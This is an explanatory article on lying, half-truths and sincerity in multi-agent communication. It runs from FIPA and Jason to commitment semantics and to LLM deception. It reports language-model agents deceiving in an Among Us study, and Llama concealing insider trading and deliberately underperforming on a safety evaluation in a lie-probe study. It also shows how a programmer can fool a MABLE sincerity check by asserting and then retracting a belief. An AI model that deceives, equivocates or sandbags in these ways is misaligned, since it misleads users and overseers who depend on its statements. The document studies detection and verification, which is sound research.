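A lie can also become true after it is told. In another of van Ditmarsch's examples, Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3. Each knows only their own number and that the two are one apart. Anne says truthfully that she does not know Bill's number. Bill then says "I know your number", which is a lie, because for all he knows Anne has 2 or 4. Anne believes him. Bill could know her number only if he had 1, so she wrongly concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. Bill can now rule out 4, because with that number Anne could not have reached any conclusion. He therefore knows that she has 2, and his earlier claim has become true. The sincerity condition concerns what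 the speaker believes when it sends the message, so somebody who checked Bill's claim after Anne's announcement would wrongly clear him.

### Dishonest agents in Jason

Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, had earlier separated lies from bullshit in multi-agent systems by whether the speaker has access to the truth. Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018), in *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, brought such distinctions into working programs, using the language Jason. A Jason agent keeps an explicit list of beliefs and consults it when choosing a plan, so the definitions translate into code quite directly. For the van, a seller's plans could look like this:

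```
+!lie(Buyer) : ~sound(gearbox)
   <- .send(Buyer, tell, sound(gearbox)).

+!bullshit(Buyer) : not sound(gearbox) & not ~sound(gearbox)
   <- .send(Buyer, tell, sound(gearbox)).

+!half_truth(Buyer) : ~sound(gearbox) & passed(inspection) &
                      infers(Buyer, passed(inspection), sound(gearbox))
   <- .send(Buyer, tell, passed(inspection)).
```

In each plan, the part after the colon is a condition on the seller's beliefs, and the part after the arrow is what the seller does. `~` marks something the seller believes is false, while `not` marks a belief the seller doesn't have. The first two plans send identical messages and differ only in their conditions. The third also needs a belief about how the buyer reasons, which researchers call a theory of mind. An agent withholds information if none of its plans mention the gearbox.

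Jason's `.send` command does not compare the message with the sender's beliefs, so the programmer has to enforce sincerity. By default, the receiving agent adds whatever another agent tells it to its own beliefs and records the source. It may then hold both `sound(gearbox)` and `~sound(gearbox)`, like the credulous buyer, but a Jason agent does not infer every other statement from the contradiction.

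### Language models playing Among Us

Programmers write a Jason agent's lies, but an agent built on a language model can invent its own. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the forms such deception takes in a text version of the game Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. The impostors secretly kill crewmates and win once there are as many impostors as crewmates. When a player finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors hold three rounds of discussion and then vote on whom to eject.

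Meta's model Llama 3.2 played every role. The experiment ran 100 games for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors, 1,100 in all, with four to eight players per game. The instructions gave each agent its role and objective without telling it to deceive. Google's model Gemini then labelled what the agents said in meetings, once by type of speech act and once by type of deception.

Milkowski and Weninger report that 98% of utterances were directives, which try to get others to do something ("Let's all check Electrical next"). Representatives, which put something forward as true, made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said. For deception, the labels were:

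| Type | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Vague or noncommittal language that misleads while staying technically true | 91.2% |
| Falsification | Stating something known to be false | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Leaving out relevant facts without stating a falsehood | 0.7% |
| Unclassified | Missing or garbled output | 6.0% |

Read literally, a sincerity rule would have forbidden very little of this dishonesty. Only falsification clearly breaks `B_i φ`, the condition that the speaker believes what it says. Concealment in this scheme is often a half-truth, as when an agent says that it finished its tasks quickly but leaves out a killing nearby. The rule applies even less to the many directives, because FIPA's *request* doesn't require the sender to believe its content. An impostor that urges the others to vote out an innocent player wants them to do it, so its request is sincere.

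The labels behind these percentages are only partly reliable. Gemini gave each utterance a single speech-act label, so "I saw Red in Storage, let's vote Red out" has to be either an assertion or a directive, whereas FIPA's standard would treat it as two messages. Gemini labelled all 34,882 utterances three times, and its three speech-act labels matched for only 40.9% of them. The deception labels were more consistent, with 87.2% identical across runs, and on a sample of 50 utterances Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time. But the deception scheme has no category for honest speech, and Milkowski and Weninger also apply it to crewmates, who have much less to hide, so some of the equivocation is probably ordinary vagueness.

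Some of the equivocation may also be lying. In one example, a player says that it was near Storage but "didn't really see what happened". If that player is the killer, it knows the statement is false, so a sincerity rule would forbid it. The true share of lies could therefore be well above 2.2%.

Deception made no clear difference to who won. The mix of deception types did not differ significantly between games won and lost, and the number of deceptive utterances of each type did not predict the result. Equivocation rose with the number of ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger read as a response to suspicion, but games with more ejections also have more meetings and so more talk of every kind.

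Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalizes outright falsehoods but tolerates ambiguity, or even rewards it. If so, training has affected these agents much as a sincerity rule would affect a dishonest seller, by making it easier to mislead with true statements than to lie. The experiment can't confirm this, because it had no comparison model without such training. It also used only one model, from 2024, and they acknowledge that others may behave differently.

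## Whether an observer can check that an agent is sincere

A rule against lies and bullshit protects a buyer only if somebody can tell when a seller breaks it. A simple program can check that a message is well formed, but checking that the sender believed it is much harder, as FIPA admitted. Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, quote FIPA's statement that showing an implementation to be correct with respect to the semantics "is not a problem which has been solved". FIPA did not indicate how anyone might solve it.

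### The conformance problem

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, defines the problem as deciding whether a program respects the semantics of a communication language whenever it communicates in that language. The semantics attaches a condition to each type of message. For FIPA's *inform*, the condition includes `B_i φ`, which means that the sender believes what it sends. These conditions work like any other software specification, so the task is to prove that the program meets the relevant condition whenever it sends a message.

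The word "whenever" means that tests alone can't establish this. A seller's agent might lie only when a van's gearbox is failing and the buyer has no mechanic, in which case it would pass any number of trials with sound vans.

How much an observer can establish also depends on what it can see. For this reason, *Verification and Compliance Testing* (Guerin and Pitt, 2003), which considers electronic markets where agents enter legally binding contracts, distinguishes several kinds of verification. Messages alone don't show whether an agent is sincere. The lying and bullshitting sellers written in Jason send the same text as an honest seller with a sound van would. A mechanic can later show that the message was false, but the seller may have made an honest mistake. To check sincerity, an observer therefore has to look inside the agent's program.

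### What does Avi believe?

Munindar Singh, a critic of FIPA's approach, argued that even reading an agent's code wouldn't let an observer check its sincerity. In his example, an agent called Avi tells an agent called Bob that it is raining. An observer with all of Avi's code still wouldn't know what in it would show that Avi believes this.

Checking whether the string `raining` appears in a data structure named `beliefs` is a poor test of whether Avi believes it is raining. Most working agents have no such structure, so requiring one would exclude them from the language. Even when an agent has one, its contents don't settle what the agent believes, because two agents with identical `beliefs` may behave quite differently if the rest of their code differs. But if we don't require an explicit structure, people can claim whatever they like about Avi's beliefs.

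It may still be useful to describe Avi as having beliefs, as Labrou and colleagues allowed. But Singh argued that the code doesn't determine which such description is correct. Whether the program complies then depends on how its designer documents it, and a designer could make it comply by adding a comment that the program is correct. Singh concluded that the meaning of messages should be based on public commitments instead.

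The argument works against FIPA's standard, which uses `B_i` without defining it for programs. It doesn't show that no definition could work.

### Can a computer decide the question?

Wooldridge (1998) formalized the problem in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. His framework consists of the agents' programs, their possible local states, the communication language, a second language for stating the conditions on messages, and rules for interpreting both languages. The framework is verifiable if one can decide from a program's text whether the program meets the condition on each message it sends.

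An observer can't always check whether an agent using FIPA's language is sincere, and the same is true of KQML under its formal semantics. Both languages state their conditions in logics that combine quantifiers such as "every" and "some" with operators for belief and intention. Even without those operators, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one formula follows from others. FIPA also assumes that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so an observer with a complete list of an agent's basic beliefs might still be unable to work out whether the agent believes a particular message.

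A less expressive language avoids this. One of Wooldridge's verifiable examples uses classical propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no quantifiers. Suppose a seller stores a list of propositional formulas and may inform a buyer of φ only if φ follows from the list. An observer can always check this with a truth table, but a table for 30 yes-or-no facts about a van has about a billion rows. The problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, though practical solvers are often much faster than a truth table. In this language, the seller can't say anything that needs a quantifier.

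### Knowledge instead of belief

Wooldridge's 1999 paper addresses Singh's difficulty by replacing belief with a kind of knowledge that any program has. A program's local state consists of the line it has reached and the current values of its variables. Two states of the whole system are indistinguishable to agent i if i's local state is the same in both. The definition of knowledge and the rule for *inform* are then:

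```
s ~_i t       i's line and variables are the same in s and t

K_i φ at s    φ is true at every state t of the run with s ~_i t

do_i(inform_ij(φ))  ⇒  K_i φ
```

The last line means that if i informs j of φ, then i knows φ. The definition applies to Avi even if its code has no structure called `beliefs`. For example, if Avi has a variable that equals 1 only when it is raining, then Avi knows that it is raining whenever the variable equals 1.

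Wooldridge illustrates the rule with a short program for agent i, which in plain words runs:

```
0:  set x to 5
1:  if x is 5, jump to line 3
2:  inform j that x is not 5
3:  refrain from informing j that x exceeds 6 until x is 7
4:  if x exceeds 6, jump to line 7
5:  add 1 to x
6:  jump back to line 4
7:  inform j that x exceeds 6
```

The program sets x to 5, so line 1 jumps to line 3 and line 2 never runs. Line 2 would be harmless anyway, because it would run only if x were not 5. On line 3, the agent undertakes not to inform j that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7. The rule for *refrain* requires the agent to know that it will keep this undertaking. Lines 4 to 6 raise x to 6 and then to 7. When x is 7, the test on line 4 succeeds, and line 7 informs j that x is greater than 6.

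This message satisfies the rule. The value of x is part of the agent's local state, so x is 7 in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the current one. The agent therefore knows that x is 7 and so greater than 6. It has also kept its undertaking, because it sent nothing about x before x reached 7. If the agent instead informed j at line 7 that x is greater than 7, the program would break the rule.

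Wooldridge only sketches the formal proof, which he calls straightforward but lengthy. He translates the program into a formula that describes all its possible runs, then derives the rules for each message from that formula.

### The price of using knowledge

Every state is indistinguishable from itself, so if agent i knows φ in some state, φ is true in that state. Wooldridge's rule therefore requires messages to be true as well as sincere. FIPA's belief operator does not guarantee truth, because an agent's beliefs may be false.

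This makes it much stricter on honest agents. Suppose the van seller reads a gearbox sensor and passes on the result. If the sensor can ever show "sound" for a failing gearbox, some possible run of the system contains a false *inform*, and the program does not conform. The seller may still inform the buyer that its sensor reads "sound". Most of what a real agent says about the outside world depends on sources that can be wrong. The agent in Wooldridge's example avoids this problem by reporting only its own variable.

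The rule is too lenient in another respect. A program that stores a 600-digit number counts as knowing the number's prime factors, even if it has no way to compute them, because the factors are the same in every state where the number is the same. If the programmer guessed the factors correctly, the program could send them without breaking the rule. Sakama and colleagues would call this bullshit if the program had no belief about whether the factors were correct. The rule also permits half-truths. The seller knows that the van passed its inspection in March, so it can tell the buyer this in order to make the buyer infer that the gearbox is sound.

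Wooldridge's language also includes a promise, *commit*, which FIPA's lacks. An agent may commit to an action α before some condition φ comes true only if it knows that it will act in time:

```
do_i(commit_ij(α, φ))  ⇒  K_i ¬(¬do_i(α) W φ)
```

The expression `p W q` means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does. Wooldridge comments that the rule allows for φ never coming true and α never happening, but the formula rules this out, because in that case the part in brackets is true and its negation is false. Taken literally, the formula would let a courier promise a delivery only if nothing could stop the van from arriving.

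The new definition doesn't make conformance decidable in general either. The variables range over all natural numbers, so a program can carry out any computation. A program that runs a computation and then sends a falsehood conforms exactly when the computation never finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes. Wooldridge offered the language only as a proof of concept. It gives conformance a precise meaning and lets people prove it for particular programs.

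### Model checking in MABLE

The check can be automated if a system has finitely many states. Wooldridge and colleagues built MABLE, a programming language for such systems that resembles C but gives each agent an explicit store of beliefs, desires and intentions. A programmer adds claims about how the system should behave. The compiler passes the program and a claim to SPIN, a model checker, which generates every possible run and reports a counterexample if the claim fails. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) had already described this way of checking conformance.

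The main example has two agents, each with three beliefs about the values of variables. The first agent believes that a is 10, b is 2 and c is 5. Each agent picks one of its beliefs at random, informs the other of it and waits for a message in return. The claim for the first agent was:

```
claim [] ( (happens agent1 send(inform agent2 of (a == 10));)
           -> (believe agent1 (a == 10)) );
```

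The symbol `[]` means "always". The claim is that whenever agent 1 is about to inform agent 2 that a is 10, agent 1 believes that a is 10. Wooldridge and colleagues found that the claim held. They then deleted the line that gave agent 1 this belief and let it send messages without a precondition. The claim failed, because in some runs agent 1 sent a message it did not believe.

Programmers using MABLE define the meaning of each message in a separate file. If the file makes belief a precondition of *inform*, an agent that tries to send something it doesn't believe must wait until it believes it, which may mean waiting forever. This prevents the agent from lying, and is close to FIPA's description of sincerity as an ability.

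The same file determines how messages affect the receiver. A credulous receiver comes to believe every *inform*, while a sceptical one concludes only that the sender wants it to believe the content. The check confirmed that credulous receivers always end up believing what agent 1 sends. For sceptical receivers, the result depends on their programming.

These systems are very small, and the method is hard to apply to larger ones because the number of states grows so quickly. MABLE's designers considered a language more like Java but gave up the idea for this reason. A MABLE system also can't take outside input while it runs, so a programmer who wants to include the weather, or another firm's agent, has to write a model of it. The sincerity claim covers only the first half of FIPA's precondition for *inform* and omits what the sender thinks the receiver already believes.

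A programmer who wants to deceive the checker has an easier way than hiding states from it. MABLE lets an agent add and remove beliefs at will, so a seller could contain these lines:

```
assert((believe seller (gearbox == 1)));
send(inform buyer of (gearbox == 1));
retract((believe seller (gearbox == 1)));
```

Suppose 1 stands for a sound gearbox, and the seller records the actual fault in a variable whose name doesn't reveal it, then uses that variable to set its reserve price. The seller still counts as believing that the gearbox is sound when it sends the message, so it satisfies the claim. MABLE's designers don't discuss this case. Singh's objection applies here too, with a line of code in place of the designer's comment. This kind of check can find honest programmers' mistakes, but a dishonest programmer can write the program to pass it.

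### Beliefs as data in AgentSpeak

*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) gives a semantics for agents written in one programming language, AgentSpeak, rather than for all agents. Jason is an implementation of AgentSpeak. The language already had a precise definition of what an agent believes, desires and intends, so the meaning of a message could refer to these without guesswork. An agent's list of beliefs is called its belief base.

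Their rules mainly concern the receiver, which they thought earlier work had neglected. The rules specify how each type of message changes the data that represent the receiver's mental state, but not what the receiver does next, which depends on its plans and circumstances. An agent sends a message whenever it reaches a communicative action in a plan it is carrying out, usually one written by a programmer.

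This makes Singh's question easy to answer for a Jason seller. An observer with access to the running agent can check whether `sound(gearbox)` is in the belief base when the seller sends that message. The observer would not find it there for the lying seller or the bullshitting one. But a programmer could again store the fault under a misleading name and put a false entry in the belief base.

Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that their semantics formally covers only AgentSpeak agents, though they think the same ideas would suit other languages. It does not cover, to use their example, old software inside a wrapper that lets it exchange FIPA or KQML messages. No definition specifies when the old program believes something, so nobody can prove that the combined agent is sincere. Many firms would probably build their agents this way, because they already have working booking and stock systems.

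All of these methods require the observer to have the program's code, and some also require the code to be written in a particular language. A firm is unlikely to give a competitor the code that sets its prices. It might show the code to an auditor, but the auditor would also have to check that the firm keeps running that version.

### What a language model believes

An agent built on a language model has no belief base, and no programmer wrote the plans it follows. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, none of them labelled with a belief such as `raining`. Wooldridge's definition still applies in principle, since the weights and the text the model is processing make up a local state, but under it the model knows very little. A model that receives a forged inspection report is in the same state as one that receives a genuine report with the same wording, so if forgeries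 are possible, it can't know from the report that the van passed.

Researchers have therefore tried to measure belief. They usually call a model's statement a lie if the model believes it to be false, and they infer the model's beliefs from its behaviour in other settings. For instance, if a model correctly names the capital of France when asked plainly but gives a different city when told to deceive, the second answer is presumably a lie.

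One approach uses only the model's answers. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, followed a suspected lie with a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and trained a simple classifier on the replies. They trained it only on GPT-3.5's lies about factual questions, but it also worked on other models and on lies in a sales scenario. A buyer could use this method without access to the seller's system, as long as the seller's agent answers the extra questions.

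Another approach is to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained one probe on responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on simple role-plays. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where Meta's Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

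The probe scored a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the dataset. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

When lies are rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose a marketplace carries 100,000 messages, 100 of them deceptive, and the probe performs as well there as in the study. The probe would catch nearly all of the 100, but it would also flag about 1,000 honest messages, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. That is accurate enough to choose which messages a person should review, but not to fine a seller.

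It is also unclear whether such detectors respond to disbelief or to something that usually accompanies it in the examples, such as playing the part of a liar. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, in seven datasets that vary the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about. All three detection techniques they tested, some using internal activations and some not, systematically missed certain types of lie. The techniques did worst where the transcript alone doesn't reveal whether the model lied. A buyer usually can't tell from the transcript whether the seller is lying, because it sees the seller's message but not the van.

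Probes also require access to the model's activations. The firm that runs the model has this access, but the buyer normally doesn't, so the buyer would have to rely on the seller, or the seller's model provider, to run the probe and report the result honestly.

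## Messages as public commitments

A buyer that can't inspect the seller's program still has a copy of every message the seller sent. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) proposed using this public record to define a message's meaning by the obligation it creates rather than the belief behind it. He points to auctions, where raising a hand counts as a bid whatever the person meant by it, and to online shops, where pressing "submit" authorises a charge to the customer's card. If agents' messages work the same way, a seller that promises to deliver a van owes the buyer a van, even if it never intended to deliver one.

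### The form of a commitment

A social commitment is an obligation of one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor, which messages create and change. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, write it with four places:

```
C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)
```

The debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent comes true. For example, `C(seller, buyer, paid, delivered)` means that the seller must deliver the van if the buyer pays. An unconditional commitment has `T`, for "true", as its antecedent.

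The following can happen to a commitment:

- **Create:** the debtor takes it on, usually by sending a message such as an offer.
- **Detach:** the antecedent comes true, so the debtor now owes the consequent unconditionally.
- **Discharge:** the consequent comes true, which ends the commitment. A seller may deliver before the buyer has paid.
- **Cancel:** the debtor withdraws from it.
- **Release:** the creditor lets the debtor off.
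- **Delegate:** another agent takes over as debtor, such as a haulier that will deliver the van.
- **Assign:** another agent takes over as creditor, such as a firm to which the buyer has resold the van.
- **Violate:** the antecedent has come true, but the consequent never does.

If neither the antecedent nor the consequent ever comes true, the commitment simply expires.

A dishonest debtor could abuse some of these operations. A seller's commitment would be worthless if the seller could cancel it after taking the money. Singh therefore makes cancelling subject to further commitments, which he calls metacommitments, such as one to refund the buyer. Delegation would be just as easy to abuse if an agent could name any debtor. Chopra and Singh give the example of a bookseller, EBook, that offers Alice a book for $12 and names another firm, BookWorld, as the debtor. They reject this because an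 agent can commit only itself, but EBook can pass the order on if BookWorld has already committed to accepting such orders.

### A purchase without a delivery

Suppose the van costs €4,000, with payment due by Tuesday and delivery by Friday. Under Chopra and Singh's definitions, an offer and an acceptance each create a commitment.

| Event | Seller's commitment | Buyer's commitment |
|---|---|---|
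| Seller offers the van | Created: `C(seller, buyer, paid, delivered)` | None |
| Buyer accepts | Unchanged | Created: `C(buyer, seller, delivered, paid)` |
| Buyer pays on Tuesday | Detached: `C(seller, buyer, T, delivered)` | Discharged |
| Friday ends with no delivery | Violated | Discharged |

An observer can tell who broke a commitment from the message log, the bank's record of the payment and a delivery record with no entry by Friday. The buyer has done what it committed to do and the seller hasn't, so the seller is the violator. The observer doesn't need the seller's code or a theory of what the seller believes.

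Under commitment rules, a seller that sincerely agrees to deliver but later changes its mind and doesn't deliver has violated a commitment, even though it broke no rule under FIPA's definition of *agree*. If a seller agrees with no intention of delivering but delivers anyway, it has broken FIPA's rule but kept its commitment.

Without the deadlines, an observer could never conclude that the van will not arrive. But the deadlines don't settle who has to act first. Each commitment in the table depends on the other party's act, so if the buyer doesn't pay and the seller doesn't deliver, both commitments expire and neither party has broken one. A buyer that turned down another van in the meantime has no complaint against the seller.

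The observer also needs to know what each message committed its sender to. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011) collects the positions of nine researchers, including Singh, who gives the example of a price quote. In a shop, a quote is normally a firm offer, while on a stock market it may only report the last traded price. A seller that quotes €4,000 and then refuses to sell at that price has violated a commitment in the shop but not on the stock market. Singh concludes that no fixed set of message types suits every purpose and that each community should define its own.

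Even if both agents agree on the definitions, they may disagree about the state of the deal. Chopra points out in the same collection that messages can cross in transit, so a customer may conclude that a merchant is committed to deliver while the merchant concludes that it is not. This could happen if the merchant withdrew an offer just as the customer accepted it. Chopra and Singh had already designed versions of the operations that avoid such mismatches. A dishonest merchant could also deny having sent the offer. Signed messages, such as the payment mandates in some newer protocols, make this harder.

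### Three commitments in one statement

Singh's semantics covers statements of fact as well as promises. He took from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that a speaker makes three claims with every utterance: that it is true, that it is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in making it. A hearer may challenge any of them. Singh turned each claim into a commitment, so that when agent x informs agent y of φ, x takes on the following:

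```
Truth:        C(x, y, φ)
Sincerity:    C(x, y, B_x φ)
Entitlement:  C(x, G, inform(x, y, φ) ⇝ φ)
```

This earlier notation has no place for an antecedent. G, the creditor of the third commitment, is the group or institution in which the agents interact, such as a marketplace. Singh explains this commitment as one to having reason to know φ, but the formula is stricter. The arrow stands for strict implication, so φ must be true in every possible situation in which x informs y of it. A seller that relies on a fallible gearbox sensor would break this commitment even when the sensor is right. Wooldridge's knowledge rule had the same problem.

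The table below uses Singh's looser explanation and applies the three commitments to what a van seller might say.

| What the seller does | Truth | Sincerity | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the gearbox sound, knowing that it is failing | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Calls it sound because a normally reliable sensor misread it | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Calls it sound without having looked, and happens to be right | Kept | Broken | Broken |
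| Says truthfully that the van passed in March, to hide the fault | Kept | Kept | Kept |

A mechanic can check only the first of these commitments, and that check cannot distinguish the liar from the seller with the faulty sensor. To do that, the buyer would have to find out what the seller believed. Singh allows that an agent may reveal its insincerity, for instance by sending contradictory statements at about the same time. But he thinks that nobody can safely determine another agent's sincerity in an open system, where agents come from different designers and serve different interests. He concludes that the sincerity part of the meaning cannot be used there, although he keeps it in the definition.

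Entitlement may be easier to verify, since a marketplace could require the seller to provide the sensor reading or mechanic's report it relied on. This would expose a seller that made its claim without checking, unless it could forge the evidence.

### Fornara and Colombetti's version

Singh defined his commitments in a temporal logic. *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) defines commitments as software objects that a program can store and update. Each object records a debtor, a creditor, a content, a condition and a state. The possible states include conditional, active, fulfilled, violated and cancelled, and only the creditor can cancel a commitment.

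Their definitions of the main messages are short. In plain words:

```
inform(a, b, P)    a makes a commitment to b that P
promise(a, b, P)   a makes a commitment to b that P
request(a, b, P)   a sets up a precommitment of b to a that P
```

A precommitment is an obligation that the other agent has not yet accepted. The receiver of a request can accept it, reject it, or do what was asked. If the receiver does none of these before a time limit, the precommitment lapses. Precommitments solve a problem in Singh's paper. Its table of meanings makes the receiver of a request the debtor, but Singh writes that the sender only expects the receiver to commit.

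Fornara and Colombetti define informing and promising the same way. They acknowledge that philosophers distinguish the two, and that the difference may matter for how a system handles violations, but they leave it out. The difference probably does matter, because a seller that misses Friday's deadline can still deliver on Saturday, while one that gave a false mileage can only correct its statement and compensate the buyer.

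Their definition of a proposal settles who goes first in a purchase. Suppose the buyer proposes to pay €4,000 by Tuesday if the seller will then deliver by Friday. The proposal combines a conditional promise by the buyer with a conditional request to the seller. Once the seller accepts, the buyer's commitment to pay becomes active, while the seller's still depends on the payment. There are then three possible outcomes:

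- The buyer doesn't pay. The buyer is in violation and the seller owes nothing.
- The buyer pays and the seller doesn't deliver. The buyer has fulfilled its commitment and the seller is in violation.
- Both perform, and both commitments are fulfilled.

If the two agents wait for each other, at least one of them is now at fault. But once the buyer has made the proposal, it has to pay before it knows whether the seller will deliver.

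### What happens to a lie

*Computational logics and verification techniques of multi-agent commitments* (El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues) describes a merchant that informs a customer that a shipment will arrive on Monday. If it doesn't arrive, the merchant has broken a rule under FIPA's semantics only if it didn't believe its own message, which the customer can't check. Under a commitment semantics, the merchant is in violation whatever it believed. The customer no longer has to prove a lie, but a merchant whose lorry broke down gets the same record as one that never sent the goods.

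Many lies concern things that nobody else can check. For example, a seller might claim that another buyer has already offered €4,200. If such an offer would appear only in the seller's private messages, the buyer can't show that the claim is false, so no violation is recorded.

Fornara and Colombetti's rules show what a working system might record in such cases. A component called a notifier marks the content of each commitment true or false. If a statement must hold throughout a period, the notifier marks it false as soon as it fails, or true at the end of the period if it never does. If a statement need only become true at some point in the period, the notifier marks it true when that happens, or false at the end if it never does. Fornara and Colombetti assume that the notifier has the correct facts, but a real one would have to rely on reports.

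The default set by the designer determines how the notifier marks a claim that cannot be checked. Suppose the seller states that the gearbox will be sound all week, and nobody inspects it. The notifier has no report of a fault, so on Sunday it marks the statement true and the commitment fulfilled. In this model a statement marked true can never become false later, so the mark stands even if a mechanic finds on Monday that the gearbox had been failing for a month. The notifier can also mark a true statement false, and an honest seller a violator, if the seller states that a garage changed the oil at some point in March and the garage has lost its records.

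Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, in the collection by Chopra and colleagues, question whether an assertion creates an obligation at all. They give the example of someone saying that meat ought to be ready because it has been in the oven for 90 minutes, which doesn't mean that the meat has a duty to be ready. In their view, what an agent asserts ought to be true in the same sense, because assertions are supposed to be reliable signs of how things are. They accept that promises do create personal obligations. Singh replied that one framework can cover two kinds of commitment, practical commitments to act and dialectical commitments to stand by a claim. This distinction would let a marketplace treat a false statement differently from a missed delivery, but it wouldn't help the marketplace tell whether the statement was a lie.

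The truth commitment therefore rules out honest mistakes, which the sincerity condition allows, but permits lies that turn out to be true. Half-truths satisfy both rules, because a seller that mentions the March inspection commits itself only to the claim that the van passed.

### Should a standard still require sincerity?

Standards bodies distinguish the normative parts of a document, which are binding, from the informative parts, which only give guidance. In *Some Legal Aspects of Inter-agent Communication*, Pitt and Mamdani (2000) argue that the sincerity condition belongs in the informative part. They consider it useful guidance for agents that cooperate, but don't think it should be part of a message's meaning in every setting. They also distinguish what a message means in isolation from what it means in a particular conversation or application, and argue that this helps bring out the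 legal implications of what agents say to each other.

A telephone directory service can follow the guideline. In a market, a binding condition that nobody can check lets dishonest designers appear to comply while restricting honest ones. If the general standard drops the condition, the rules of a particular market can still prohibit lying and set a penalty, but a buyer can't infer from the message type alone that the seller believes what it says.

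Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006), in *Grounding and the expression of belief*, take a middle position. They keep the vocabulary of belief but record only the beliefs that an agent has publicly expressed. Their operator `G_K φ` means that φ is publicly established, or "grounded", in the group K. When agent i informs agent j of φ in front of K, the conditions before and after, in the notation used for FIPA, are:

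```
Before:  ¬G_K B_i φ ∧ ¬G_K B_j φ ∧ ¬G_K ¬B_j φ ∧ ¬G_K ¬B_i φ
After:   G_K B_i φ ∧ G_K I_i B_j φ ∧ G_K B_i ¬B_j φ
```

The conditions before the act concern only what the agents have already expressed. Neither may have expressed that it believes φ or that it doesn't. Afterwards, i is on record as believing φ, intending j to believe it, and thinking that j doesn't believe it yet.

This removes the contradiction that Sally's lie about the rain caused in FIPA's theory. After she tells Harry that it is raining, it is grounded between them that she believes it is raining (`G_K B_sally rain`), while she privately believes that it is dry (`B_sally ¬rain`). The two are consistent because a grounded belief doesn't imply a private one in this logic. Gaudou and colleagues write that members of the group may privately think the speaker lied, but they can't deny that the speaker has incurred a commitment.

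The rule catches an agent that contradicts itself in front of the same group. A seller that has told a group of buyers that the gearbox is failing can't then inform them that it is sound. Read literally, the rule would also stop an honest seller from announcing that it has since repaired the gearbox. This is because Gaudou and colleagues had not yet added an account of how grounded information changes over time.

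An agent can still tell different groups different things. In one example, agent 0 privately thinks that agent 2 is smart but tells agent 1 that it isn't. When agent 2 joins the conversation, agent 0 says that agent 2 is smart. The logic permits this because agent 0 is addressing a different group each time. A seller could likewise tell one buyer that the gearbox is new and another that it is the original, and only someone who saw both conversations would notice the contradiction.

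*A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language*, which Gaudou, Herzig and Longin wrote with Matthias Nickles, uses this approach to give FIPA's language a semantics that an outsider can verify. The outsider can verify that an agent expressed a belief, but if the gearbox turns out to be failing, the record doesn't show whether the seller lied or was mistaken. In Singh's version, the seller would at least have broken the commitment to truth either way.

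### After a violation

Marking a commitment as violated does not compensate a buyer that has lost €4,000. In the collection by Chopra and colleagues, Frank Dignum objected that commitment semantics only moves the problem elsewhere, because nobody has defined how an agent's commitments affect its behaviour. *Logical formalization of social commitments* (2009) similarly objects that commitments are unrelated to agents' reasoning, and adds that the notion lacks a clear definition. Chopra replied that commitments are only meant to establish whether an agent has complied. What happens to an agent that hasn't is a separate question, though any penalty depends on first establishing that it didn't comply.

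Chopra's reply is fair as a defence of the semantics, but agents with opposed interests need the penalty too. One option is to create a second commitment that takes effect if the debtor violates the first. In Chopra and Singh's example, a merchant commits to giving the customer a discount on the next purchase if it takes payment and doesn't deliver:

```
C(merchant, customer, violated(merchant, customer, paid, delivered), discount)
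```

A merchant that kept the money can also break this second commitment, and a third would not help. The sequence has to end with someone who can act without the debtor's cooperation. Chopra and Singh note that the customer's only recourse may be to escalate to the surrounding business context, such as the courts. In the same collection as Dignum, Fornara and Colombetti suggest that institutions could impose sanctions or spread information about an agent's reputation.

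Any such penalty for a false statement will also fall on honest mistakes, because they look the same as lies. Honest sellers will have reason to say less. Some will report only what their sensor shows, which is more accurate, but others will stop mentioning the gearbox, because silence creates no commitment.

Sanctions also depend on the agent remaining in the system. In Fornara and Colombetti's system, the debtor of a commitment is the name of a registered agent, and new agents can register at any time. *A commitment-based approach to agent communication* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2004) describes the intended setting as one in which agents from independent designers enter and leave different systems. If registration is free and nobody checks who owns an agent, a seller can take the €4,000, abandon its name and register under another. Because the violation stays with the old name, the seller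 escapes the bad reputation, any ban from the marketplace and the promised discount on a purchase that will never take place.

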